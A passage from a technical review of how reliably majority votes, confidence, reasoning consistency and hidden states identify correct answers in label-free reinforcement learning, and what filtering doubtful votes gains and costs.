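Without an outside check, selection depends on a signal from the model, such as an answer's frequency among the samples or the model's confidence in it. Competing selection rules are based on different assumptions about how well these signals separate right answers from wrong ones.

A common measure of this separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) computes it by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one. A pair counts as 1 if the correct response has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average over all pairs. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one 0.5. In the group of sixteen, each rollout with the correct answer, B, has a higher vote share than the five rollouts that gave C, D or E but a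 lower one than the six that gave A, so the AUROC of vote share is 5/11, or 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

That example compares answers to a single question. A rule that abstains also has to compare questions, to decide which votes to trust. A signal that separates easy questions from hard ones can work well for comparing questions without helping to choose between two answers to a hard one.

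### Vote share

*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) reports how accurate majority votes are with and without an agreement threshold. The MILES system builds a written store of advice on how to carry out reasoning steps and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For each question, GPT-4.1-mini writes ten responses. If enough of them agree, MILES treats the majority answer as a pseudo-label and uses it to collect advice, which then guides the model on questions where its responses disagree. We estimated the last column of the table from the other figures.

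| Test | Accuracy of all votes (%) | Questions above the threshold | Accuracy of their votes (%) | Accuracy of the other votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.2 | 442 of 500 | 96.8 | 31 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.7 | 18 of 30 | 94.4 | 8 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.7 | 17 of 30 | 76.5 | 24 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.0 | 159 of 198 | 79.9 | 40 |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 83.0 | 181 of 200 | 88.4 | 32 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 72.3 | 165 of 200 | 83.0 | 22 |

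The threshold improved the labels on every test, and most of the votes it rejected were wrong. It still accepted four wrong labels out of 17 on AIME 2025, and about one in five on GPQA-Diamond, where wrong responses can easily coincide because there are only four options. Tong and Gong set the threshold slightly below the model's accuracy on a small validation set, so they needed some labels to choose it. They also sampled GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0, which makes responses more alike and agreement less informative than at the higher temperatures usual in reinforcement learning.

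The wrong labels did no measurable harm to MILES. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 60.0% when Tong and Gong removed them and 60.3% when they left them in. But this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because MILES never updates the model and so can't make a wrong answer more probable the way GRPO does.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, provide data on stricter thresholds. They tested three open reasoning models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B for short), on 150 questions from five mathematics competitions held in 2025 and 2026. Each model answered each question by majority vote over 16 responses, then generated eight more responses to the same question. We can calculate from the reported percentages how often the original vote was right when a given number of the new responses agreed with it.

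| New responses that must agree with the vote | Questions kept (%) | Votes correct among those kept (%) | Correct votes kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| 5 of 8 | 77 | 91 | 89 |
| 6 of 8 | 69 | 92 | 81 |
| 7 of 8 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| 8 of 8 | 48 | 96 | 59 |

The loosest requirement, that five of the eight new responses agree, produces most of the gain in label accuracy. Requiring all eight to agree makes the labels only five percentage points more accurate and discards a third of the correct votes that the looser requirement kept. Even then, about 4% of the labels are wrong.

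### Vote margin

The vote margin also takes the runner-up into account. *Label-free steering* (2026) defines a margin Δ as the policy's probability of giving the correct answer minus its probability of giving the most likely wrong one. If Δ is positive, there are K possible answers and G rollouts vote, then

chance of a wrong majority ≤ (K − 1) · e^(−GΔ²/2)

With five possible answers, 36 rollouts are enough to guarantee an error below 5% if Δ is 0.5. The same guarantee takes 561 rollouts if Δ is 0.125, the lead that SCRL requires, and more than 2,200 if Δ is 0.0625, the gap in the group of sixteen. The formula is cautious, so the true error is usually lower, but it shows that a narrow lead means little in a small sample.

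The guarantee applies only when the leading answer is correct, and vote counts can't show whether it is. There is also little direct evidence that knowing the margin as well as the vote share helps much in identifying correct answers. DiagEvo's test for a close runner-up raised the accuracy of its solver's votes by only three points.

### Correcting a wrong vote

When the vote is wrong, a better signal could pick out the correct answer only if the model has produced it. Across Ma and Zhang's three models, the vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in 87.7%. Even a perfect method of choosing among the responses would therefore gain only about nine percentage points over the vote. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the other 57% of wrong votes, none of the responses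 was correct, so a selection rule could at best withhold the reward.

Ma and Zhang also tested whether new answers could correct the vote. They replaced the original winner, which they call an override, if at least five, six, seven or eight of eight new answers agreed on something else. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one and a regression if it does the opposite. Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing, so

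change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / number of cases

Ma and Zhang got the eight new answers from more reasoning by the same model, from running programs that the model wrote, or from a second model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The figures for second models are averages over three pairs.

| Source of the new answers | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
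|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate second model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate second model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model almost never changed the answer. When the original vote was wrong, fewer than five of the new responses agreed on any answer in 65% of cases, and at least five repeated the mistake in another 31%. Extra samples were much more useful for identifying doubtful answers than for correcting them, which favours abstaining over choosing a different label.

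Programs did better, probably because they fail in different ways. At least five of the eight repeated a wrong vote in only 11% of cases. Requiring five to agree gave 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six removed every regression and reduced rescues by only 0.2 per 100. The main limit was that many programs gave no usable output. Running the code also seems to matter. In a separate test, gpt-oss-20b's programs produced 15 overrides when executed, but none when the model predicted their output instead. Those 15 came from only five questions.

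Adding a more accurate second model brought the largest gains, but using that model alone worked about as well. With Qwen3-30B as the second model, R1-8B's score rose from 69.6% to 83.6%, while a vote over Qwen3-30B's eight responses alone scored 84.0%. None of the pairs clearly outperformed its stronger member. This supports the suspicion that the panel in *LLMs as a Jury* helped a small policy mainly because the panel's members were more capable. It doesn't settle the case for Co-RL, in which both models keep learning.

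Requiring more responses to agree did not always make an override more trustworthy. For the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven responses had to agree, compared with 54% when all eight did. Only five questions met the stricter requirement, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

### Token confidence and entropy

Confidence could help choose between two answers with the same number of votes, since it may differ between them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four measures of confidence, each averaged over the tokens of a response: self-certainty, negative entropy, the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, and probability disparity, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Only the log-probability depends on which token the model chose. At any given position,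 the other three give the same score whether the model chose a likely or an unlikely token.

A model's confidence is not guaranteed to track correctness. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) finds that Qwen models' confidence scores for correct and incorrect direct answers overlap heavily. The 3B model was highly confident in wrong answers more often than either the 1.5B or the 7B model, so this overconfidence did not steadily decrease with model size. Further training aimed at self-knowledge brought the AUROC to about 0.75, which means that when a correct answer is paired with an incorrect one, the incorrect one still ranks higher about a quarter of the time.

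Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, measured how tightening a confidence filter affects precision, the share of the remaining solutions that are correct. They used 200 labelled mathematics problems to train a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B as a verifier, which reads a solution and outputs "true" or "false". They then filtered the solutions it accepted, discarding the least certain first. When they ranked solutions by the probability of the verifier's output token, precision hardly changed. When they ranked them by the entropy of its output distribution, precision rose sharply, but only after they had discarded about 90% of the solutions. A second experiment, with Llama 3 8B and questions about images, showed the same pattern. With filtering by votes, by contrast, most of the benefit came from the first cut.

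Kato and colleagues attribute the difference between the two rankings to overconfident probabilities, but overconfidence that inflates every score does not change their order. If the verifier had put all its probability on "true" and "false", ranking by entropy and ranking by the probability of the verdict would give the same order. But they computed entropy over the whole vocabulary, so it may partly reflect how much probability the verifier gave to outputs other than a verdict.

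The filter improved training. The untrained model solved 25.2% of the test problems. It solved 25.6% after fine-tuning on 100,000 unfiltered solutions, 27.4% after fine-tuning on the 34,731 that the verifier accepted, and 30.1% after fine-tuning on the 2,911 of those that the verifier was most certain about. This is encouraging for strict selection, but the signal came from a separately trained verifier rather than the policy's own confidence, and Kato and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the 10% cut-off. With a smaller pool of image questions, the same cut-off left 338 examples and lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%, the same as the untrained model.

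### Consistency of intermediate steps

A response that reaches the right answer may also show it along the way. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, built a reward named CoVo, for consistency and volatility, on this idea. They split each rollout into T states, where state s_i contains the question and the first i steps of reasoning. At each state they measure how readily the model would give each of the final answers found in the group, if it had to answer at once. The distance from a state to an answer y is

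d(s_i, y) = −(1/|y|) · Σ_j log π(y_j | s_i, y_1, …, y_(j−1))

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and π is the policy. A small distance means that the model already finds the answer probable.

Consistency is the fraction of states that are closer to the rollout's own final answer than to any other. Volatility is the position of the last state that is closer to a different answer, divided by the number of states, T. Suppose a rollout has ten states, numbered 0 to 9, and states 0, 1 and 3 are closer to a different answer. Its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.3. If state 8 were also closer to a different answer, consistency would fall to 0.6, but volatility would rise to 0.8.

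Both measures separated correct from incorrect responses well. On MMLU, average consistency was 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On MATH500, average volatility was 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones. But these averages pool easy and hard questions. Models reach a stable answer early on easy questions, which they mostly get right, and switch between answers on hard ones, so some of the gap may reflect question difficulty. Consistency would also be high when a model has learned a misconception and favours the same wrong answer at every step.

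To turn the measures into a reward, Zhang and colleagues represent each rollout as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. They average the arrows of all rollouts that share a final answer, and the length of the average is the reward. This reward depends mostly on consistency, because turning every arrow by the same angle doesn't change the length of their average. For example, if two rollouts share an answer and each has a consistency of 0.5, the reward is 0.5 whether both have a volatility of 0.1 or both have a volatility of 0.9. Volatility affects the reward only when it varies among rollouts with the same answer, and it can then lower the reward by at most about 12%.

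Training with CoVo worked about as well as the alternatives. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH500 with CoVo, 67.8% with TTRL and 67.4% with GRPO using the answer key. CoVo led TTRL by 0.2 points for both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Since even the answer key gave no advantage, this test is unlikely to show much benefit from a better signal.

### Hidden representations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Hidden states may contain information about correctness that the output does not show. Researchers usually look for this information by training a probe on the hidden states of responses already marked right or wrong. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites work in which a linear probe predicted rewards nearly as well as a full reward model.

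*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested how early such a signal appears. A probe on the hidden states for the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.758, whether the eventual answer would be correct. The test excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then. Surface features of the text gave 0.515, about the same as guessing, and a classifier based on word frequencies gave 0.641. Only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong, so these figures are rough. Across questions, the hidden states had no advantage over the strongest text-only predictor, a fine-tuned language model. They did still contain information about which of two answers to the same question was correct, which is the comparison a reward needs.

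Probes require labelled examples, which label-free training is meant to avoid. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) proposes StALT, a score that needs no labels. It measures how hidden states change from token to token and from layer to layer. In correct responses from reasoning models, these changes extend over much of the response but concentrate in certain layers. StALT was competitive with strong measures based on the output or its length. The pattern was weaker in models without reasoning training and on subjects that depend mainly on knowledge, so StALT would be least useful on multiple-choice science questions, where voting already works poorly.

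### After training on the signal

Most of this evidence comes from models that were not trained to increase their agreement or confidence. When reinforcement learning rewards either one, the policy can increase its reward by becoming more consistent or confident without becoming more accurate.

Majority-vote training can make agreement useless for identifying correct answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* tracked the most frequent answer's share of the votes while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way. The share approached 100% as the model learned to answer 1 to almost every question. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the proportion of questions whose answer is 1. By then right and wrong votes were equally unanimous, so no threshold on vote share or margin could have separated them. TTRL-Guard tracked individual problems and found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, whose votes were correct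 much less often after they had stopped changing.

Confidence also becomes less informative when a model is trained to increase it. Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming problems, using either one of several confidence rewards or a reward from real test cases. Average self-certainty rose from 23.8 to above 30 with every confidence reward, but only to 24.5 with the test cases. After 105 steps of training on self-certainty, the model had high self-certainty on both correct and incorrect programs, and the score separated them less well than it did in the model trained on test cases. Part of the rise came from shorter responses, which tend to score higher regardless of the problem's difficulty.

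The evidence on CoVo is more favourable. Zhang and colleagues report that its rewards stayed accurate during training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and were more stable than majority-vote rewards, though training lasted only one pass through the data. However, a model whose answer is fixed before it reasons will score perfectly on CoVo's consistency measure, whether or not the answer is right. CoVo adds a bonus for less probable reasoning steps, which should make the model less likely to learn this shortcut.

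Training can make confidence a better signal of correctness. The Qwen models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* became more confident in correct answers and less confident in wrong ones, because their training targeted this difference instead of rewarding confidence in every answer. The closest test of how training affects hidden states as a signal is in *Right Makes Might*, which rewards rollouts for having similar hidden states at one point in the response. It does this only among rollouts already known to be correct, so it doesn't show what would happen if a policy could earn reward from its hidden states without an answer key.

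## What filtering gains and what it costs

A filter removes some wrong rewards from an update, but it leaves fewer samples to average over, which makes the update noisier. Whether filtering helps overall depends on how often the votes are wrong and how well the filter finds the wrong ones.

### When wrong rewards reverse learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study how much reward error GRPO can tolerate. They summarise the errors with Youden's index, J:

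J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the fraction of correct rollouts that earn the reward, and the false positive rate is the fraction of wrong rollouts that earn it. J is 1 for a perfect reward, 0 for a reward unrelated to correctness, and negative when wrong rollouts earn the reward at a higher rate than correct ones.

Their model follows p, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In the simplest case,

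rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other term is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, p shrinks towards 0. If J is negative, p grows towards 1. The size of J affects only the speed, so a reward with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one but leads to the same place. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

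In the group of sixteen, the majority vote rewards none of the five correct rollouts and six of the eleven wrong ones:

J = 0/5 − 6/11 ≈ −0.55

If A were the correct answer, the same votes would give J = 6/6 − 0/10 = 1. On a single question, a majority vote therefore never produces the mildly noisy reward that only slows learning. If the vote is right, J is 1. If it is wrong, then

J = −m / (1 − c)

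where m is the fraction of rollouts that give the winning answer and c is the fraction that give the correct one. (If no rollout is correct, J is undefined, and the update only moves probability among wrong answers.)

This weakens the "lucky hit" defence of unfiltered voting. In the earlier example with scattered answers, 75% of the rewards were accurate, but J is −3/15, or −0.2, because the only correct rollout received no reward, while three of the fifteen wrong ones did. Scattered answers reduce the push in the wrong direction but don't reverse it.

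J also worsens as a wrong majority grows, falling from −0.55 to about −0.96 over the three idealised updates that raised A's probability from 38% to 92%.

### What an average conceals

Suppose the vote is right on seven questions out of ten and the other three are like the group of sixteen, with a J of −0.55. The average J is (7 × 1 − 3 × 0.55)/10, or about 0.54. If we treated this average as the quality of one noisy reward, the theory would predict slow but steady progress on every question. Applied to each question separately, it predicts that the model will learn seven answers at full speed and get worse at three. A perfect filter would remove those three questions and raise the average J to 1, but the model would then learn nothing directly from them.

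The average is still informative, because an update on one question changes how the model answers others. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, giving those questions a J of −1. The average J was only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% without reversed rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed, although its average J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

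Reversed rewards also harm training less than wrong votes do. A reversed reward gives every wrong answer the same reward, so no particular mistake is favoured. A wrong vote rewards a single mistake that the model already tends to make, usually on hard questions, where the fewest sampled answers are correct.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied rewards from programming tests that consistently accept certain wrong programs, so the errors do not average out as random flips do. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 tasks, using either these tests or a much larger set. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and a manual audit found that about half of the falsely rewarded programs were definitely wrong. But when both models were measured with the larger set on new tasks, the one trained with the weaker tests was only 0.2 points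 less accurate.

This result is reassuring about persistent errors in general, but it applies poorly to majority votes. The weak tests still accepted correct programs, so their true positive rate stayed close to 1 and J could hardly become negative. A wrong majority vote has a true positive rate of 0. Zhang also found that the share of falsely rewarded programs did not grow during training, but a wrong majority grows as training continues.

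The same index shows what SCRL's negative labels achieve. Suppose that SCRL penalises D and E in the group of sixteen and leaves the other rollouts alone. GRPO depends only on relative rewards, so avoiding the penalty works like earning a reward. All five correct rollouts avoid it, as do nine of the eleven wrong ones:

J = 5/5 − 9/11 ≈ +0.18

The total probability of wrong answers should therefore fall slightly instead of rising. However, J treats all wrong answers alike. The correct answer gains probability relative to D and E but not relative to A, so this source of progress ends once D and E disappear.

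### False positives and false negatives

In practice, false positives seem to do more damage than false negatives, although J weights them equally. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, compares two of Rad and colleagues' runs, both with a J of 0.3. Accuracy reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Tan and colleagues' controlled arithmetic experiment also suggests that false positives do more damage.

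The review concludes that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger may stop progress or cause collapse. In one experiment the review covers, Egashira and colleagues (2026) rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% under clean rewards. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

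By this standard, a wrong majority is among the worst kinds of error. The policy already produces the wrong answer often, and that answer is rewarded every time until another one wins the vote. This is a good argument for withholding reward from doubtful votes, even if some of them are right.

False negatives can also hurt training, though. The review describes a rule-based checker that rejected correct mathematical answers because of their format. When the researchers fixed those errors, final accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. The review also notes conflicting advice on imperfect rewards. Some researchers recommend making sure that rewarded answers are correct, even if many correct answers are missed, and a strict vote threshold follows this advice. Rad and colleagues' theory instead supports maximising J, which also counts the missed answers.

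### The cost of a smaller sample

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, offer a simple way to estimate what discarded rollouts cost. Their method trains a model on several rewards at once, such as helpfulness and safety, and drops rollouts on which those rewards conflict. They treat the contribution of each retained rollout as an independent draw with mean μ and standard deviation s. If κ rollouts remain, then

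signal-to-noise ratio of the update = √κ · |μ|/s

Cutting sixteen rollouts to twelve, roughly as RLER does, multiplies the ratio by √(12/16), or about 0.87. The filter must make up for this loss by keeping better rollouts.

| Rollouts kept out of 16 | Signal-to-noise ratio if quality stays the same | Reduction in s needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |

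For twelve rollouts, a 13% reduction in the standard deviation is equivalent to a 25% reduction in the variance.

Liu and colleagues call their analysis heuristic, and rollouts in a group are not truly independent because GRPO compares each with the group's mean. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives formulas for the variance of the update in two other algorithms that compare rollouts within a group. With n rollouts, the variance is proportional to (n − 1)/n² for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, and to 1/(n − 1) for RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. Going from sixteen rollouts to twelve raises the variance by 30% for Dr. GRPO and 36% for RLOO. The simple formula gives 33%, so it is a reasonable guide.

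Small groups are also more likely to teach nothing at all. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that all G rollouts earn the same reward from an answer key, if the policy is correct with probability p:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.9, this is 19% with sixteen rollouts, 28% with twelve and 43% with eight. A majority vote is similar, except that it produces a signal unless every rollout agrees. A method can avoid this problem by calculating the advantages before it drops rollouts, as RLER does.

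The signal-to-noise ratio uses the absolute value of μ, so it measures how consistent an update is but not whether its direction is right. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, more rollouts make the harmful update more consistent.

### How accurate a filter has to be

We can extend the calculation to whole questions by counting wrong votes as negative signal. Suppose that every question's update has the same size and the same amount of noise, that a right vote pushes the model in a useful direction, and that a wrong vote pushes it equally hard in the opposite direction. If N questions remain and a fraction w of their votes are wrong, the useful signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

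√N · (1 − 2w)

The table applies this to a filter that discards 25 questions out of 100.

| Wrong votes among 100 questions | Wrong votes removed by a random cut | Wrong votes the filter must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

When 40% of the votes are wrong, a filter that discards a quarter of the questions helps even if it is only slightly better than chance at catching wrong votes. When 10% are wrong, it has to catch more than two thirds of them to help. When fewer than about 7% are wrong, it cannot help even if it catches them all. This may explain why SCRL's selective labelling helped on AIME 2025 but not on the easier AMC problems.

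The same formula suggests how strict a threshold should be. In Ma and Zhang's data, requiring five of eight new responses to agree with the vote raises the estimated ratio by about 28%, compared with about 25% for six or seven and only 14% for all eight. The loosest of these requirements is therefore the best by this measure.

These estimates are probably too favourable to filtering because they assume that all updates are the same size. An agreement filter keeps the questions on which GRPO can make only smaller updates. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the size of the GRPO update on a question is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half of the rollouts earn a 1 and 0.22 when 95% do. Evenly divided votes therefore allow the largest updates, but they are also among the least reliable.

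### Choosing rollouts for contrast

When the rewards are reliable, discarding rollouts can save a lot of time. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) note in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* that a processor can generate many rollouts in parallel with little memory, while updating the policy needs much more memory per rollout. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on eight processors, generating rollouts in batches of 512 instead of 8 cut the time per token by a factor of 21, but the update ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per processor.

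Their method, policy optimisation with down-sampling (PODS), generates n rollouts and trains on the subset of m whose rewards have the largest variance. There are far too many subsets to check one by one, but Xu and colleagues prove that the best one always consists of the k highest rewards and the m − k lowest, for some k. This is because replacing a reward in the subset with a more extreme one on the same side of the mean never lowers the variance. A program therefore only has to sort the rewards and try each value of k. If the rewards are all 1 or 0 and m is even, it can take the m/2 highest and the m/2 lowest.

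Across six combinations of model, task and hardware, PODS reached 99% of ordinary GRPO's best accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times faster. In four of them, ordinary GRPO generated fewer rollouts per question than PODS, so part of the speed-up may come from PODS's larger pool. In the other two, both methods generated 512 rollouts per question, and PODS was 1.7 times faster because it trained on only 128 of them. Choosing rollouts for high variance in reward worked better than choosing them at random, taking only those with the highest rewards, or spacing the choices evenly across the range of rewards. Xu and colleagues recommend training on between a quarter and a half of the rollouts.

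PODS was tested only with rewards checked against known answers. With majority votes, the rule would preserve whatever mistakes the vote makes. To keep eight rollouts from the group of sixteen, it would take four of the six A rollouts and four of the other ten. Those ten all have a reward of 0, so it would choose among them arbitrarily, and on average two of the four chosen would be B. Each A rollout would then have an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1. Averaged over the rollouts in the update, the push towards A would be 0.50, compared with 0.48 for the full group. PODS would make nearly the same wrong update with half the training work.

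PODS would give weak votes more influence, because it selects rollouts for the variance of their rewards, whether or not those rewards favour the right rollouts. If an answer wins with two votes out of sixteen, PODS keeps both of those rollouts and six others, and the average push towards the winner rises from 0.33 to 0.43. This helps when rewards come from an answer key, because two correct rollouts out of sixteen are a rare success worth learning from, but when rewards come from a vote, two agreeing rollouts are more likely to be a coincidence.

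### More samples or a stricter rule

Yan and colleagues ran SCRL and TTRL with two sampling budgets, so their results can be used to compare filtering with sampling more. The smaller budget was 32 rollouts per question, of which each method trained on 16, and the larger was 64, of which it trained on 32. Each table cell gives single-response accuracy with the smaller budget, then the larger. The average also includes AMC and GPQA.

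| Model and method | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6 → 3.9 | 66.9 → 72.8 | 31.6 → 33.5 | 33.1 → 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | 8.4 → 7.7 | 68.2 → 73.4 | 29.5 → 29.5 | 34.7 → 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8 → 19.0 | 85.7 → 83.4 | 14.5 → 10.8 | 41.6 → 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | 26.9 → 22.8 | 85.6 → 86.2 | 41.6 → 43.1 | 49.3 → 49.3 |

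For the 3B model, SCRL with 32 rollouts matched TTRL with 64, so on average the filter helped about as much as doubling the rollouts. But on MATH500, doubling the rollouts added five or six points and the filter added about one, while on AIME 2025 the filter added four to six points and the extra rollouts hardly helped. This fits the earlier result that more rollouts correct only the voting errors that come from a small sample.

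The results for the 7B model are harder to interpret because TTRL's accuracy collapsed on Minerva, and its scores there are peaks from before the collapse. Without Minerva, SCRL's average lead was 2.8 points with the smaller budget and 1.9 with the larger one. SCRL's score on AIME 2025 fell by four points when the number of samples doubled, but that is little more than one problem out of thirty. The larger budget also doubled the number of rollouts in each update, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better labels from that of less noisy updates.

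Another use of computation is to allow longer responses, which helped much more than the filter did in an experiment by Yan and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B in thinking mode on AIME 2025 with a limit of either 10,240 or 15,360 tokens per response. With the lower limit, TTRL scored 50.9% and SCRL 53.6%. With the higher limit, they scored 59.3% and 60.2%, and even the untrained model scored 51.9%.

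#### When a filter leaves too little to learn from

A filter that is too strict can hurt performance, as the 3B model's results on Minerva show. SCRL scored 29.5% with both budgets, while TTRL scored 31.6% and 33.5%. Yan and colleagues explain that many Minerva problems need physics knowledge that a small model lacks, so its answers are widely scattered. SCRL's thresholds then reject most of the votes and leave the model with little positive reward.

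They also point out that the scatter is partly artificial. Answers to physics problems can differ in rounding or notation and still be equivalent, but a program that compares them as text will count them separately. Suppose seven of sixteen rollouts are correct and write the answer in three ways, with three, two and two votes. Together they have a vote share of 0.44, enough to pass SCRL's share threshold, but the most common form has only 0.19. A correct answer written in an unusual form could receive a negative label if only one rollout used that form and its entropy was above average.

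More samples cannot solve this problem, since the votes would split in the same proportions. Looser thresholds would accept more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. A program that recognises equivalent answers is probably the better remedy, though such programs vary in how well they do this. An audit reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* found that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the original.

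With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same thresholds had the opposite effect on the same test, and SCRL scored far higher than TTRL. A threshold that helps one model can therefore deprive another of useful rewards.

### Buying a few correct labels

Instead of generating more rollouts, a developer could pay for correct answers to some of the questions. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled set to learn what correct reasoning looks like inside the model, and then uses that to decide which votes to trust.

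GeoMin takes the hidden state of each rollout's last token and rescales it to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then summarises the correct rollouts, and separately the wrong ones, by their average direction and how tightly they cluster around it. In the untrained model, the two groups overlap. GeoMin therefore separates them by first training on the labelled questions alone, with larger updates on questions where correct and wrong rollouts have similar hidden states.

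In the second stage, a vote among the policy's rollouts labels each unlabelled question. A question scores highly if the rollouts that agree with the vote resemble correct reasoning and the others resemble wrong reasoning. GeoMin splits the scores into a high group and a low group and trains only on questions that probably belong to the high group. In the group of sixteen, the A rollouts would ideally resemble wrong reasoning and the B rollouts correct reasoning, giving the question a low score. GeoMin would then discard the question, because it has no rule for changing the label to B.

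Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics problems with eight rollouts per question. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Method | Labelled questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | none | 42.7 |
| TTRL | 10% | 43.2 |
| TraPO | 10% | 43.8 |
| GeoMin | 1% | 44.2 |
| GeoMin | 5% | 46.9 |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9 |
| GeoMin | 20% | 48.4 |
| Answer key | 100% | 46.7 |

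Adding correct labels for a tenth of the questions barely improved TTRL, which still trained on every vote for the other questions. GeoMin used the same labels to filter those votes and gained almost five points more.

Comparing GeoMin with TraPO, an earlier method from the same group, shows why a filter needs to keep enough data. TraPO accepts an unlabelled question if agreement on it changes during training the way accuracy does on the labelled questions. Of the votes TraPO accepted, 81.8% were right, but it kept only 12.3% of all the right votes. GeoMin's figures were 89.5% and 88.5%. GeoMin's selection is about three times as useful by the signal-to-noise formula for whole questions, mostly because it keeps more questions.

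GeoMin's lead over the fully labelled run does not mean that filtered votes are better than correct answers, because GeoMin's first stage gives extra weight to questions the model finds confusing and the fully labelled run did not. When Zhu and colleagues removed the second stage, and so all the unlabelled questions, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to about 46.2%. Training on a tenth of the labels with this weighting came within half a point of training on all of them without it. It also beat TTRL with the same labels by three points, which suggests that TTRL's unfiltered votes did more harm than good, although the difference in weighting could explain some of the gap.

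Filtering took only 5.7% of the training time, while generating rollouts took 46.8%. Doubling the number of rollouts could therefore lengthen a run by nearly half, even before counting the larger updates. Labels also require resources, and how much depends on the subject.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, put GeoMin, TraPO, TTRL and several other methods into one training system and report the same mathematics scores as *GeoMin*. Many of the same researchers worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication. The two papers also report different scores for full supervision on tests outside mathematics. It scores 70.0% in *GeoMin*, slightly above the GeoMin method's 69.5%, but 69.0% in *DE-Venus*, slightly below it.

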